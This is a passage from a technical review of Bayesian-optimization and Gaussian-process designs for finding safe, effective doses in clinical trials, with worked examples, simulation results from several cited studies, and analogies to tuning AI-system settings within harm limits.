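With a tolerance of 0.25, the trial can start at level 1, which a uniform prior would have barred. If none of the first three patients has a DLT, level 2 becomes admissible before anyone has taken it. If one of them has a DLT, the excess probability is 22% at level 1 and 49% at level 2, so the next cohort stays at level 1. The same result gave an excess probability of 65% under a uniform prior, and the difference is due entirely to the prior.

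Anyone using this method should check what the two judgements imply, because that also depends on the latent standard deviation. Raising it to 2, which would normally express more doubt, moves the prior means further apart, to DLT rates of 4% and 81%, because the tail probabilities stay at 10%. Seno and colleagues chose their value by assuming that the standard deviation lies between 0.5 and 3, which is a wide range for a number with this much influence.

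Seno and colleagues also let doctors name a likely MTD. The prior mean at that dose becomes logit(0.3), and a new line runs from there to one of the two end points. If the doctors name level 2, the prior mean at level 1 rises to −1.34. The probability that the lowest dose has a DLT rate above 35% is then about 30%, which contradicts the 10% the doctors started with. They also suggest taking the likely MTD from the first few cohorts of the trial itself. Those patients' results then count twice, once in the prior mean and once in the likelihood.

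Willard and Golchi found that their simulated results were sensitive to the prior mean but barely changed with different priors on the kernel's parameters. They suggest that models from toxicology could inform the prior mean.

### Harm measured as a score

Counting DLTs loses information when harm comes in degrees. For their sleep apnoea design, Willard and Golchi built a burden score by multiplying the grade of each side effect by a weight and adding up the results. The weight was 5 for insomnia, nausea and dry mouth, and 1 for the other side effects. They modelled the logarithm of the score, and a limit on the average log score is less sensitive to a rare, very heavy burden than a limit on the average score would be.

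Suppose that each observed score is the true mean harm at that setting plus normal noise with variance τ². The posterior is then also normal, and no sampling is necessary if the kernel's parameters are known. Write **y** for the list of scores, **m** for the prior means at the settings tried, **K** for the table of kernel values between those settings, **k**(*x*) for the kernel values between them and a new setting *x*, and **I** for the identity matrix. The posterior mean and variance at *x* are

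μ(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + τ²**I**)⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

*s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + τ²**I**)⁻¹ **k**(*x*)

The first formula starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the surprises, meaning the gaps between the scores and their prior means. Nearby settings usually get the most weight. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts what the trials have revealed. If the harm limit is *h*, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then

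excess probability at *x* = Φ((μ(*x*) − *h*) / *s*(*x*))

The scores do not appear in the variance formula. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that this makes the stated uncertainty unreliable when the GP is a poor model of the real curve. An unexpectedly bad score raises the predicted harm around it, but unless somebody changes the kernel, the stated uncertainty is the same as it would be after an expected score.

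### The same result under two length-scales

In this example, the harm score has a limit of 0, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1 at every setting, and a noise variance of 0.25. Before any trial, the excess probability is 50% everywhere. The team tries setting 0 and observes a score of −1, well below the limit. It now has to decide whether setting 0.25 is safe enough to try next.

With a length-scale of 1, the kernel value between the two settings is exp(−0.25² / 2) = 0.969. With only one observation, **K** + τ²**I** is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The posterior mean at 0.25 is (0.969 / 1.25) × (−1) = −0.775, and the variance is 1 − 0.969² / 1.25 = 0.248, so the standard deviation is 0.498. The limit is therefore 0.775 / 0.498 = 1.56 standard deviations above the predicted harm, and the excess probability is 0.06.

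| At setting 0.25 | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel value | 0.969 | 0.607 |
| Predicted harm | −0.775 | −0.485 |
| Variance | 0.248 | 0.706 |
| Excess probability | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With a tolerance of 0.25 | admitted | barred |

Both columns use the same observation, so whether the next person is exposed to setting 0.25 depends on an assumption about smoothness that the team made before it had any results. The search allows that setting if the length-scale is at least about 0.28. After this one result, the search may go up to 0.89 length-scales away from setting 0, so doubling the length-scale doubles the permitted step.

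Repeating the safe trial hardly helps if the length-scale is short. Even if the team ran setting 0 a million times and the scores averaged −1, the excess probability at 0.25 would fall only from 0.28 to 0.22. With a length-scale of 1, it would fall almost to zero.

Pramanick and Karvonen report that a GP is generally under-confident when its length-scale is too short and over-confident when it is too long. A short length-scale is therefore the cautious choice only after good results. Suppose that the prior mean is −1 instead of 0, because the team expects little harm, and that setting 0 then scores +1. At setting 0.5, a length-scale of 1 gives an excess probability of 0.75. A length-scale of 0.25 gives 0.22, because the harmful result has little effect on the estimate there, which stays close to the optimistic prior. With the shorter length-scale, the search could go straight from a harmful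 result to an untested setting.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, simulated how a wrong length-scale affects a search meant to avoid every unsafe setting. They allowed the algorithm a 1% chance of failure and ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 invented curves. With a length-scale four times too long, 12.57% of runs included unsafe trials. That figure needs some caution because they also report 943 failures in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst curve, and an average cannot be higher than the worst case. Either figure is roughly ten times the allowed rate. With a length-scale five times too short, the search performed worse.

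Using the wrong type of kernel mattered less. Fiedler and colleagues generated curves from a Matérn kernel and modelled them with the squared exponential, which produces smoother curves. They saw essentially no difference in performance, and suspect this was because the length-scale was right. In one experiment in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), a different algorithm also stayed safe with several wrong kernels, though without a theoretical guarantee.

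### Why a few results cannot supply the length-scale

Most GP software estimates the length-scale from the data by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the observed results most probable. This method can fail badly when a search starts with safe settings.

One observation contains no information about the length-scale, since it takes two settings to see how fast harm changes. Two observations can be worse than one, because they can make the maximum-likelihood estimate of the length-scale infinite. Suppose the team in the example also tries setting 0.05 and gets another −1. Two equal scores are most probable if the curve is perfectly flat, so the likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows. With an infinite length-scale, the excess probability is 0.4% at every setting, however far it is from the two the team has tried. Scores of −1 and −0.5 also give an infinite estimate,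 because noise could easily explain the difference.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved a more extreme version for data without noise. If all the results differ from the prior mean by the same amount, the estimated length-scale is infinite and the predictive uncertainty vanishes, even with two observations. Estimating the variance of the curve along with the length-scale fails in the same way, as does choosing the length-scale by cross-validation, which predicts each result from the others.

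Allowing for noise keeps the uncertainty above zero, but in Karvonen and Oates's numerical examples, the estimated length-scale still appeared to become infinite once the assumed noise was large enough. Harm data from people are very noisy, and an overdose-controlled search starts where everyone expects little harm. Its first results are therefore likely to be similar and reassuring, and such data produce an over-long length-scale and a large next step.

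A prior on the length-scale can keep the estimate finite. Karvonen and Oates consider this rather arbitrary, because the prior then largely determines the answer. It is still the better option, because the assumption is visible and open to challenge. Willard and Golchi put an inverse-gamma prior on the length-scale for each drug, centred at roughly 0.9 of the dose range in their main simulations, and averaged the predictions over the posterior. They found that the kernel priors hardly mattered, but this offers limited reassurance because they had chosen those priors to suit the response surfaces they then simulated, which nobody can do in a real trial.

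Averaging can also admit a setting that one plausible model would rule out. If length-scales of 1 and 0.25 are equally plausible in the worked example, the single observation cannot distinguish between them, and the averaged excess probability at setting 0.25 is 0.17. This is within the tolerance, although the excess probability under one of the two length-scales is not. A more careful rule would admit a setting only if its excess probability is within the tolerance for every length-scale the team finds plausible.

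### Evidence from outside the search

The length-scale has to come mostly from outside the harm data. Seno and colleagues base theirs on doctors' knowledge that toxicity rises with dose. A length-scale well below the width of the dose range produces curves that rise and fall, so they set it to 1, the full width, which makes a rising curve likely but not certain. The same argument applies to an AI parameter only if there is a separate reason to think that harm rises steadily with it.

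The prior can also be estimated from earlier searches. *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior* (2018) describes estimating the whole prior from previously optimised functions, provided the new function comes from the same distribution. A team tuning the same parameter on a tenth similar customer-service assistant might plausibly meet that condition, but it might not hold for a drug with a new mechanism or an assistant built on a new model. Past data can also mislead because earlier teams were avoiding harmful settings. Their records may show a long flat stretch but not the steep rise in harm beyond it, in which case the fitted length-scale will be too long for the steep region.

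Laboratory and sandbox tests don't have this gap, because a team can run plainly harmful settings when no real person is exposed. A sandbox is therefore the best place to learn how steeply harm can rise. Fiedler and colleagues stress that a search with strict safety requirements can't have a separate tuning phase, since every trial used to estimate smoothness already has to be safe. But harm may change more smoothly in the sandbox than in real use. Simulated users may all react alike, while real ones include a few who react very badly to a small change. Averaging over many test runs can also hide a sudden jump in harm, as can testing only widely spaced settings.

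Experts can also help choose the length-scale, though few could name a value directly. It is easier to show them curves drawn from the prior at several length-scales and ask which would surprise them, or to ask how much a good result at one setting would reassure them about another. If they put the correlation between settings half the range apart at 0.5, the kernel formula gives a length-scale of 0.42. Experts can mislead when they reason from ordinary cases, because they may never have seen the setting at which a drug overwhelms the liver or an assistant starts giving dangerous advice.

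All of these judgements depend on how the inputs are scaled. Seno and colleagues space the dose levels evenly from 0 to 1 regardless of the milligram amounts, so if 1, 2 and 10 mg are consecutive levels, the step from 1 to 2 mg counts the same as the step from 2 to 10 mg. For an AI parameter that runs from 0.001 to 1, a length-scale of 0.25 means something quite different on a logarithmic scale than on the original one. The team has to choose the scale before judging how far apart two settings can be before a good result at one stops being evidence about the other.

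## Finding the highest tolerable dose

A GP gives every dose an excess probability, but a trial also needs rules for choosing the next dose and for naming the MTD at the end. *Bayesian optimization for estimating the maximum tolerated dose* (Takahashi and Suzuki, 2021) provides both for a single drug. Its design uses data on toxicity but not on efficacy.

### From the first cohort to the final choice

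The trial begins without the model, because with almost no data the GP would mostly repeat its prior.

1. The first cohort gets the lowest dose.
2. If nobody in a cohort has a DLT, the next cohort gets the next dose up. After the first DLT of the trial, the next cohort gets the same dose again.
3. This start-up phase ends once two patients in total have had DLTs, or once a cohort has taken the highest dose.
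4. The statistician then fits the GP to the log odds of a DLT and draws a large sample of dose–toxicity curves from the posterior.
5. Four safety rules remove some doses and leave an admissible set.
6. The next cohort gets the admissible dose with the highest expected improvement. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the planned number of patients have taken part.

With a target DLT rate of 30%, the design discards any dose whose estimated rate is 40% or more at the end of the trial. It then selects as the MTD the remaining dose most likely to have a true rate between 25% and 35%.

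Takahashi and Suzuki also tried treating the DLT counts as normally distributed instead of binomial, but in their simulations this often led to recommended doses above the MTD.

The improvement in step 6 is a reduction in distance from the target. If π(*x*) is the DLT rate at dose *x* and θ is the target, the distance is *g*(*x*) = |π(*x*) − θ|. Write *g*⁺ for the smallest average distance at any dose, according to the posterior. Then

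expected improvement at *x* = average of max{0, *g*⁺ − *g*(*x*)}

Here is an invented case with a 30% target and only three possible DLT rates for each dose, all equally likely.

| | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible DLT rates | 22%, 25%, 28% | 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Distance from target, in points | 8, 5, 2 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Average distance | 5 | 10 |
| Improvement on 5 | 0, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Expected improvement | 1.0 | 1.7 |

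Dose 4 has the highest expected improvement, although it has a two in three chance of being over the limit. Its score would be the same if its worst possible toxicity were 90% instead of 50%, because any result worse than *g*⁺ counts as zero. The distance also treats 5 points too toxic the same as 5 points too mild. Expected improvement therefore doesn't control overdosing, so step 5 has to provide all of the protection.

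### What a cut-off of 0.9 lets through

The four safety rules are:

- **Lowest dose.** If the excess probability at the lowest dose is above τ₁, only the lowest dose is admissible.
- **Cut-off.** Every other admissible dose must have an excess probability below τ₂.
- **No skipping.** The next dose can be at most one level above the current one.
- **Step down.** If two or more patients have DLTs at the current dose, the next dose must be at least one level lower, unless the trial is already at the bottom.

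For a 30% target, Takahashi and Suzuki set τ₁ to 0.5 and τ₂ to 0.9. A dose that is 89% likely to be too toxic therefore passes the cut-off, whereas EWOC trials typically exclude any dose for which that probability is above 25%. Under the five-dose prior from the previous section, every dose would pass before anyone had been treated, even the highest, which has an 86% probability of being too toxic. The ban on skipping doses keeps an early cohort away from that dose.

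The same thing can happen late in a trial. Seno and colleagues, who use the same cut-off, describe a simulated trial of 36 patients that ends by recommending the fourth of five doses. By then the fifth dose was still admissible, with an excess probability of 84%, and only its poor acquisition score prevented patients from being assigned to it.

The step-down rule reacts faster than the cut-off but is crude. At the correct dose, with a true DLT rate of exactly 30%, two or more patients in a cohort of three have DLTs 22% of the time, and the rule would then wrongly lower the dose. At a rate of 50%, it would lower the dose after half of all cohorts. Seno and colleagues left the rule out of their design because they thought it might make dose selection inefficient. The original wording leaves open whether the two DLTs must occur in the same cohort, so anyone who keeps the rule should specify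 this. If DLTs from earlier cohorts at that dose also count, the chance of a step down within the first six patients at a dose with a 30% DLT rate rises to 58%.

For a target of 10%, Takahashi and Suzuki lowered both τ₁ and τ₂ to 0.4, because the design overdosed patients more easily at that target. They chose these values by balancing correct MTD choices against overdoses in simulation. Neither 0.9 nor 0.4 is based on a judgement of how bad an overdose is compared with an underdose, so neither is a tolerance in the way that EWOC's 0.25 is.

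An earlier version of the design gives some idea of how much the safety rules matter. In *A Curve Free Method based on Bayesian Optimization*, Takahashi and Suzuki (2020) placed only one restriction on the next dose, which was that it could not skip a level. With a 10% target and the MTD at the lowest of six doses, that version treated 77.6% of patients above the MTD, compared with 45.5% under the CRM. On a similar problem with eight doses, the 2021 version treated 31.5% above the MTD, compared with 38.9% under the CRM. The 2021 version also had a new start-up phase, prior and acquisition function, so the reduction in overdosing cannot be attributed to the rules alone. The acquisition function probably contributed little, since exploratory simulations for the 2021 paper found hardly any difference between the old one and expected improvement.

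### How the design performed

The main simulation ran 1,000 trials in each of ten scenarios. Each trial had eight doses, 36 patients in cohorts of three and a 30% target. The table compares the GP design with the CRM (in its power-model form) and the product-of-beta method. Like the GP design, the product-of-beta method avoids a fixed curve. It links the doses through the extra risk that each step up adds. Each cell gives the percentage of trials that chose the right dose, then the percentage of patients treated above the MTD.

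| True DLT rates | GP design | CRM | Product-of-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTD is the lowest dose (30% to 95%) | 75.9 / 23.8 | 66.2 / 40.4 | 67.9 / 38.9 |
| MTD is the fourth dose (5% to 70%) | 59.2 / 16.0 | 57.0 / 21.2 | 47.9 / 28.1 |
| MTD is the highest dose (1% to 30%) | 23.7 / 0 | 12.0 / 0 | 37.6 / 0 |
| Average of nine scenarios | 52.2 / 11.3 | 46.5 / 16.3 | 52.2 / 19.1 |

The average leaves out a scenario in which every dose was too toxic. Across the other nine scenarios, the GP design and the product-of-beta method were equally accurate, but the GP design overdosed far fewer patients. When the lowest dose was the MTD, about nine of 36 patients were overdosed under the GP design and about 15 under the CRM.

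The comparison favours the GP design in two ways. Takahashi and Suzuki adjusted its prior and cut-offs after looking at results on these scenarios, which nobody can do before a real trial. The CRM also had weaker safety rules: it could not skip doses or escalate straight after a DLT, but it had no limit on excess probability. Some of the reduction in overdosing may therefore come from the rules rather than the GP, and the simulation cannot separate the two.

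A fourth method shows that a strict-looking tolerance can protect patients very little. It assumed that each dose's DLT rate was 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 60%, and barred any dose with a 20% or greater probability of being at 60%. This cut-off did not rule out a dose at 40%. When the lowest dose was the MTD, 78.1% of patients received doses above it. When the highest dose was the MTD, the method never chose it. A cut-off of 0.2 is not necessarily safer than one of 0.9, because the two apply to different levels of harm, so a reviewer has to check which level each probability refers to.

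### The cost of small steps

The GP design did worst when the highest dose was the MTD, and only 5.8% of its patients, about two per trial, received that dose. The ban on skipping doses explains part of this. With eight doses, a trial cannot reach the highest before its eighth cohort, and each trial had only twelve. Repeating a dose uses one of the four spare cohorts, and stepping down and climbing back uses two.

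Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, shows how a cap on each dose increase can keep a trial from reaching the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The simulated drug has an MTD of 50 units. The trial starts at 6 units, raises the dose by at most 3.5 units per cohort of three patients, and never lowers it. A trial with 30 patients allows nine increases, so the last dose cannot exceed 37.5 units, 25% below the MTD, however good the model is. Both of the study's main models reached 37.5 units in every trial of that size.

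With 45 patients, the highest reachable dose is 55 units, and only the last two cohorts can receive more than 50, so the cap itself accounts for much of the overdose control. A design that always escalated, regardless of results, would put just six of the 45 patients above the MTD and miss it by 10%. Some of the simpler models in Lee's comparison had an average error of exactly 10% on several toxicity curves. Low overdose counts in such a study are therefore weak evidence that a model is cautious. Running the same simulation with a model that always escalates would be a useful check.

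Before a trial or any similar search, the team can count the steps from the starting dose to the highest dose it might want to recommend. If the planned number of cohorts is barely enough to cover those steps, the team can start higher, use fewer levels or enrol more people. It can also allow bigger steps, but that is the riskiest option, particularly with a cut-off as loose as 0.9.

### Forcing the curve to rise

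Doctors expect toxicity to rise with dose, but a Gaussian process allows curves that dip. To test whether ruling out such curves would help, Takahashi and Suzuki repeated the 30% simulations but kept only posterior samples in which the DLT rate never fell as the dose increased.

The restriction didn't help. Averaged over all ten scenarios, correct choices fell from 56.4% to 54.8%, and the share of patients given doses above the MTD hardly changed. When the lowest dose was the MTD, correct choices fell from 75.9% to 69.8% and overdosing rose from 23.8% to 27.4%. Takahashi and Suzuki explain that curves that start low and end high are more likely to rise all the way, so keeping only rising curves lowers the posterior toxicity estimates at low doses and raises them at high ones. If the lowest dose is the MTD, this makes it look safer than it is.

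The unrestricted GP did not need the assumption because its prior mean already rose with dose, as did the true curves. This result is weak evidence of how a GP with a flat prior mean would perform.

How the restriction is imposed also affects the results. Lee modelled toxicity scores with Bayesian regression trees, which build a curve by adding up many small step functions. One version allowed only rising steps. Another fitted the steps freely, then replaced each sampled curve with the closest one that never falls. The first version had a smaller error on five of seven toxicity curves. The second led to as few or fewer DLTs on all seven, and on a curve that rose exponentially it averaged 0.72 DLTs per trial, compared with 2.24 for the first.

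The slope of the prior mean had a much bigger effect than the ban on dips. Takahashi and Suzuki set the slope with a parameter δ borrowed from the CRM. A larger δ makes the prior mean steeper and escalation slower.

| | δ = 0.03 | δ = 0.05 (main setting) | δ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, MTD at the top | 37.1% | 23.7% | 14.1% |
| Right dose, MTD at the fifth dose | 45.3% | 52.0% | 43.8% |
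| Patients above the MTD, MTD at the fifth dose | 15.1% | 8.9% | 7.4% |

With the gentlest slope, the GP design nearly matches the product-of-beta method when the MTD is the highest dose. But in the scenario where the MTD is the fifth dose, the design overdoses 70% more patients with this slope than at the main setting. When the MTD is the lowest dose, the slope makes almost no difference, presumably because the lowest-dose rule already keeps the trial there. A protocol should therefore report results for several slopes. Takahashi and Suzuki suggest trying at least 0.02 on either side of the chosen δ.

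### When to stop the trial

In the scenario left out of the averages above, the true DLT rates ran from 40% at the lowest of the eight doses to 80% at the highest, so no choice among them could have brought the expected rate below 40%. The GP design kept 89.2% of patients on the lowest dose, and 40.5% of all patients had DLTs, or about 15 of 36. The CRM had a similar DLT rate of 41.3%.

The simulation still counted the lowest dose as correct because it was closest to the target, so the GP design scored 94% correct choices. The simulation also counted only the higher doses as overdoses, although every patient received a dose above the 30% limit. The four safety rules cannot prevent this because they always allow the lowest dose, so the trial needs a separate rule for ending with no recommendation.

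Seno and colleagues end the trial if the excess probability at the lowest dose reaches 0.9. Such a rule will sometimes end a trial whose lowest dose is acceptable. In four of their scenarios the lowest dose was the MTD, so every completed trial chose that dose or a higher one, and trials that chose no dose must have stopped early. These made up between 18% and 23% of trials under their preferred design, and between 32% and 35% under the Bayesian optimal interval design, which had an additional stopping rule.

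Waiting for more patients can reduce false alarms. In the 2020 comparison by Takahashi and Suzuki, a rival method dropped a dose only after at least six patients had taken it and its excess probability was above 0.95. Under a uniform prior and a 30% limit, two DLTs in the first three patients are enough to cross a threshold of 0.9, while the stricter rule requires four in the first six.

| True DLT rate at the lowest dose | Two DLTs in 3 patients | Four DLTs in 6 patients |
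|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 7% |
| 40% | 35% | 18% |
| 60% | 65% | 54% |

Waiting cuts false alarms by two thirds at a dose whose true rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is 30%, but three more people take the drug before the trial can stop. If the true rate is 60%, about two of them will have a DLT. The delay may be worth it when animal studies strongly support the lowest dose, but it probably isn't when the drug is poorly understood and its toxicities are severe.

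A low tolerance also makes trials more likely to stop early. Wang and Love simulated two-drug trials that ended if, three times in a row, no permitted combination met the toxicity criterion. With a tolerance of 0.3, at most 3% of trials stopped early under any acquisition function. With a tolerance of 0.1, between 7.5% and 16.75% did, depending on the function, even though an acceptable combination always existed.

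### Looking for the boundary

Seno and colleagues sort the doses into those within the limit and those above it, rather than looking for the dose closest to the target. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of sorting level-set estimation. If toxicity rises with dose, the MTD lies where the two groups meet. The GP covers the whole dose range, so that point can fall between two listed doses. If one dose is almost certainly within the limit and the next is almost certainly over it, there may be a better dose between them that isn't on the list.

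Their trial starts with the Bayesian optimal interval design until two patients have had DLTs or a cohort has taken the highest dose. The GP then takes over, with the same admissible set as before except for the step-down rule. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability that dose *d* is within the limit, which is one minus its excess probability. The acquisition function is

α(*d*) = *p*(*d*)^*r* × min{*p*(*d*), 1 − *p*(*d*)}

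The first factor is a safety weight. The second is the probability of putting the dose in the wrong group, so it is largest when the excess probability is 50%. With *r* = 0 the safety weight disappears, so a dose with an excess probability of 60% scores the same as one with 40%. A larger *r* favours the safer dose.

| Excess probability | Score with *r* = 0 | Score with *r* = 1 | Score with *r* = 3 |
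|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.105 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

Up to *r* = 1, the dose with the highest score still has a 50% chance of being too toxic. Above that, the score on the safe side is *p*^*r*(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*), or an excess probability of 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 3, for example, the peak is at an excess probability of 25%. Treating an overdose as *k* times as bad as a missed opportunity gives a tolerance of the same form, 1/(1 + *k*). Seno and colleagues tested values of *r* only up to 1.25.

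However, the weight does not replace a cut-off. A dose that is almost certainly safe scores near zero because there is little left to learn about it. If the only choices have excess probabilities of 1% and 60%, the method picks the second even with *r* = 3, because the second scores 0.026 and the first scores 0.010.

Seno and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials in each of 20 scenarios, half with a 20% target and half with a 30% target. Each trial had five doses and up to 36 patients. The results are averages over all the scenarios.

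| Design | Right dose chosen | Patients above the MTD | Final choices above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set, *r* = 0 | 58.4% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Level-set, *r* = 1 | 62.1% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Expected improvement, no step-down rule | 60.1% | 19.3% | 23.3% |
| CRM | 57.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Bayesian optimal interval | 52.2% | 19.0% | 20.8% |

Raising *r* from 0 to 1 reduced overdosing in all 16 scenarios where overdosing was possible and improved the choice of dose in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The added caution had a drawback only when the MTD was high. In one scenario where the MTD was the highest dose, the share of patients who received it fell from 48.1% to 42.4%, though the final choice was right about as often. Seno and colleagues recommend *r* = 1 for targets between 20% and 30%. The Bayesian optimal interval design had the lowest share of final choices above the MTD, but it also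 stopped the most trials without choosing a dose.

The level-set design with *r* = 1 and expected improvement differ by only about two percentage points on each measure. Both use the same GP, prior and admissible set, so for a single drug the choice between these two acquisition functions matters less than the prior slope did in the earlier simulations.

Look-ahead scoring, a more elaborate acquisition function, raised the risk of overdosing in exploratory simulations by Seno and colleagues. It tests the setting where a yes-or-no result is expected to have the largest effect on the classification of every other setting. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) derived formulas for this effect in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, and the method gave clear gains on their benchmark problems and in a task that measures how well people see faint patterns. In the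 dose-finding simulations, it tended to choose doses that no patient had yet received. Seno and colleagues did not publish the figures, so the size of the added risk is unknown, but an increase makes sense. The first result at an untried dose is usually the most informative, and in a trial that starts at the lowest dose, the untried doses are mostly the higher ones. The vision task did not have this problem, because showing someone a pattern too faint to see does no harm.

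## Seeking the most benefit within the harm limit

With many newer drugs, the benefit levels off or falls at higher doses while the side effects keep increasing. Trials of these drugs therefore increasingly look for the optimal biological dose, the one with the best trade-off between benefit and toxicity, rather than the MTD.

### When more of a drug stops helping

A higher dose can cause more side effects with almost no extra benefit. In the MARIPOSA trial, patients with sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep, took 75 mg of atomoxetine with either 2.5 or 5 mg of aroxybutynin. Wang and Love report that the lower dose prevented 7.16 breathing interruptions an hour compared with placebo, and the higher dose prevented 7.20. But 59% of patients on the higher dose had a dry mouth, compared with 24% on the lower one.

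Tuning an AI system is more like this than like a search for the MTD, because developers want the system to be useful and have no reason to prefer the most harmful setting that is still permissible. Usefulness may also peak partway along the range. For example, an assistant that volunteers more information may become more helpful up to a point, after which the extra information makes the answer harder to find.

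Wang and Love define the best combination as the one with the highest mean efficacy among those whose mean toxicity is within the harm limit. Staying well below the limit does not make a combination rank higher. If both MARIPOSA doses were within the limit, the higher dose would be best because it prevents an extra 0.04 interruptions an hour.

Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, choose the final dose with a utility score that also penalises harm below the limit:

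*U* = 1 − [(*T*/*T*_max)^*p* + ((1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*_min))^*p*]^(1/*p*)

*T* is the probability of a DLT and *E* the probability that the drug works. *T*_max is the highest acceptable *T*, *E*_min is the lowest acceptable *E*, and *p* controls how much extra toxicity a gain in efficacy can justify. With *p* = 2, *T*_max = 30% and *E*_min = 20%, a dose with 10% toxicity and 50% efficacy scores 0.29, while a dose with 25% toxicity and 55% efficacy scores about zero. A rule that chose the most effective dose within the toxicity limit would pick the second dose.

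Chien and colleagues also tested simply recommending the highest dose that passes the safety check. In most of their 18 simulated scenarios, this led to many more wrong recommendations than the utility score did. It did slightly better in three scenarios, where efficacy kept rising with dose and the highest safe dose was the best one for every patient.

### Why a weight is not enough

Constrained expected improvement is the usual acquisition function for this kind of search. It multiplies the expected gain in benefit by the probability that the setting is within the harm limit. If *b* is the best benefit so far, a setting's predicted benefit is μ with standard deviation *s*, and its predicted harm is μ_h with standard deviation *s*_h, then

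score = [(μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*)] × Φ((*h* − μ_h)/*s*_h), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/*s*

Here *h* is the harm limit, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Multiplying the two parts is valid if the benefit and harm models are independent. Willard and Golchi found that their design, which uses this score, still performed fairly well in simulations where benefit and harm were strongly correlated.

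The invented system from earlier has a dial from 0 to 10, a harm limit of 20 and a best usefulness score of 50. Suppose position 9 is also available, with a predicted harm of 24 ± 8 and a predicted usefulness of 70 ± 15.

| Dial position | Expected improvement | Probability of being within the limit | Constrained expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | over 99.9% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 93% | 4.0 |
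| 7 | 8.4 | 69% | 5.8 |
| 9 | 20.6 | 31% | 6.4 |

The search would try position 9, which is more likely than not to be over the limit. If position 9 were unavailable, the search would try position 7, which has a 31% probability of exceeding the limit. That probability would have to rise above 52% before position 5 ranked above position 7.

The weight discourages risky settings but cannot rule them out, because a large enough expected gain always outweighs it. In the score, a harmful trial counts the same as a harmless trial that gains nothing, with no deduction for the injury. The search therefore still needs an admissible set, and at a tolerance of 25% this again leads to position 5.

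### A design for two groups of patients

Willard and Golchi's design looks for the best combination of the two sleep apnoea drugs, separately for patients with mild or moderate apnoea and for those with severe apnoea. Each drug has five dose levels, so there are 25 combinations. The severe group has a higher harm limit, equivalent to an average side-effect burden score of about 7 instead of 4, because these patients may accept more side effects for a larger benefit.

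The efficacy and toxicity GPs each model both patient groups, so results from one group also inform predictions for the other.

1. The first two patients in a group take the lowest level of both drugs.
2. The region of permitted combinations expands from that corner on a fixed schedule.
3. The next two patients get the permitted combination with the highest constrained expected improvement.
4. The statistician refits both GPs and draws many pairs of efficacy and toxicity surfaces from them. In each pair, one combination is the most effective within the limit. The share of draws in which a combination comes out best is its probability of being the best.
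5. The search in a group ends when these probabilities are concentrated enough, or when the trial reaches 120 patients. The final choice is the combination with the highest probability.

The stopping rule in step 5 measures concentration by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each combination's probability of being the best. Entropy is zero when one combination is certain to be the best, and 3.22 when all 25 are equally likely. Willard and Golchi tried stopping trials once entropy had stayed below a threshold between 1.25 and 1.45 at three consecutive checks. Four equally likely combinations have an entropy of 1.39, so these trials could stop with considerable doubt about which combination was best.

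The expanding region gives little protection. At the speed Willard and Golchi chose, every combination is available by the third cohort at the latest, whatever happened to the first four patients. The design also sets no risk tolerance for choosing the next combination, so only the weight in the acquisition function keeps patients away from toxic ones. It includes a rule for stopping when no combination looks safe enough, but Willard and Golchi switched this off in their simulations. They argue that these drugs have shown no serious side effects and that at least one combination should be acceptable. This argument is reasonable when the side effects are dry mouth and insomnia, but it would not justify using the design where a bad setting can cause serious injury.

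Without early stopping, the design found the best combination for severe patients in 77% of simulated trials, for the other patients in 48%, and for both groups in 40%. A random guess would be right for a given group 4% of the time. At most 20% of final choices exceeded the harm limit. Stopping earlier meant trials needed fewer patients, but it made correct choices rarer and toxic ones more common. Willard and Golchi suggest considering stopping thresholds up to 1.35 if the sponsor can accept that as many as 30% of trials will end on a combination that is too toxic.

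In other simulations with two patient groups, the chance of finding the best combination for both fell from 20–34% in easier scenarios to about 10% when the two combinations were far apart. In the group for which the drugs were more toxic, the share of final choices above the harm limit exceeded the 20–30% that Willard and Golchi describe as typically acceptable.

All three of their performance measures concern the final choice: whether it was correct, whether it was too toxic, and how large the resulting loss was. None includes the number of patients who received toxic combinations before that choice was made.

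### Four ways to choose the next combination

Wang and Love counted those patients too when they compared acquisition functions, using the same simulated response to the sleep apnoea drugs. Each trial had 40 participants from one patient group, who joined in cohorts of two after the four initial observations. The simulations used tolerances from 0.5 down to 0.1, which Wang and Love state as cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 on the probability of being within the limit. Each trial ended by selecting the admissible combination with the highest predicted efficacy.

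Wang and Love compared constrained expected improvement with three other acquisition functions:

- The knowledge gradient aims to raise the predicted efficacy of the final choice.
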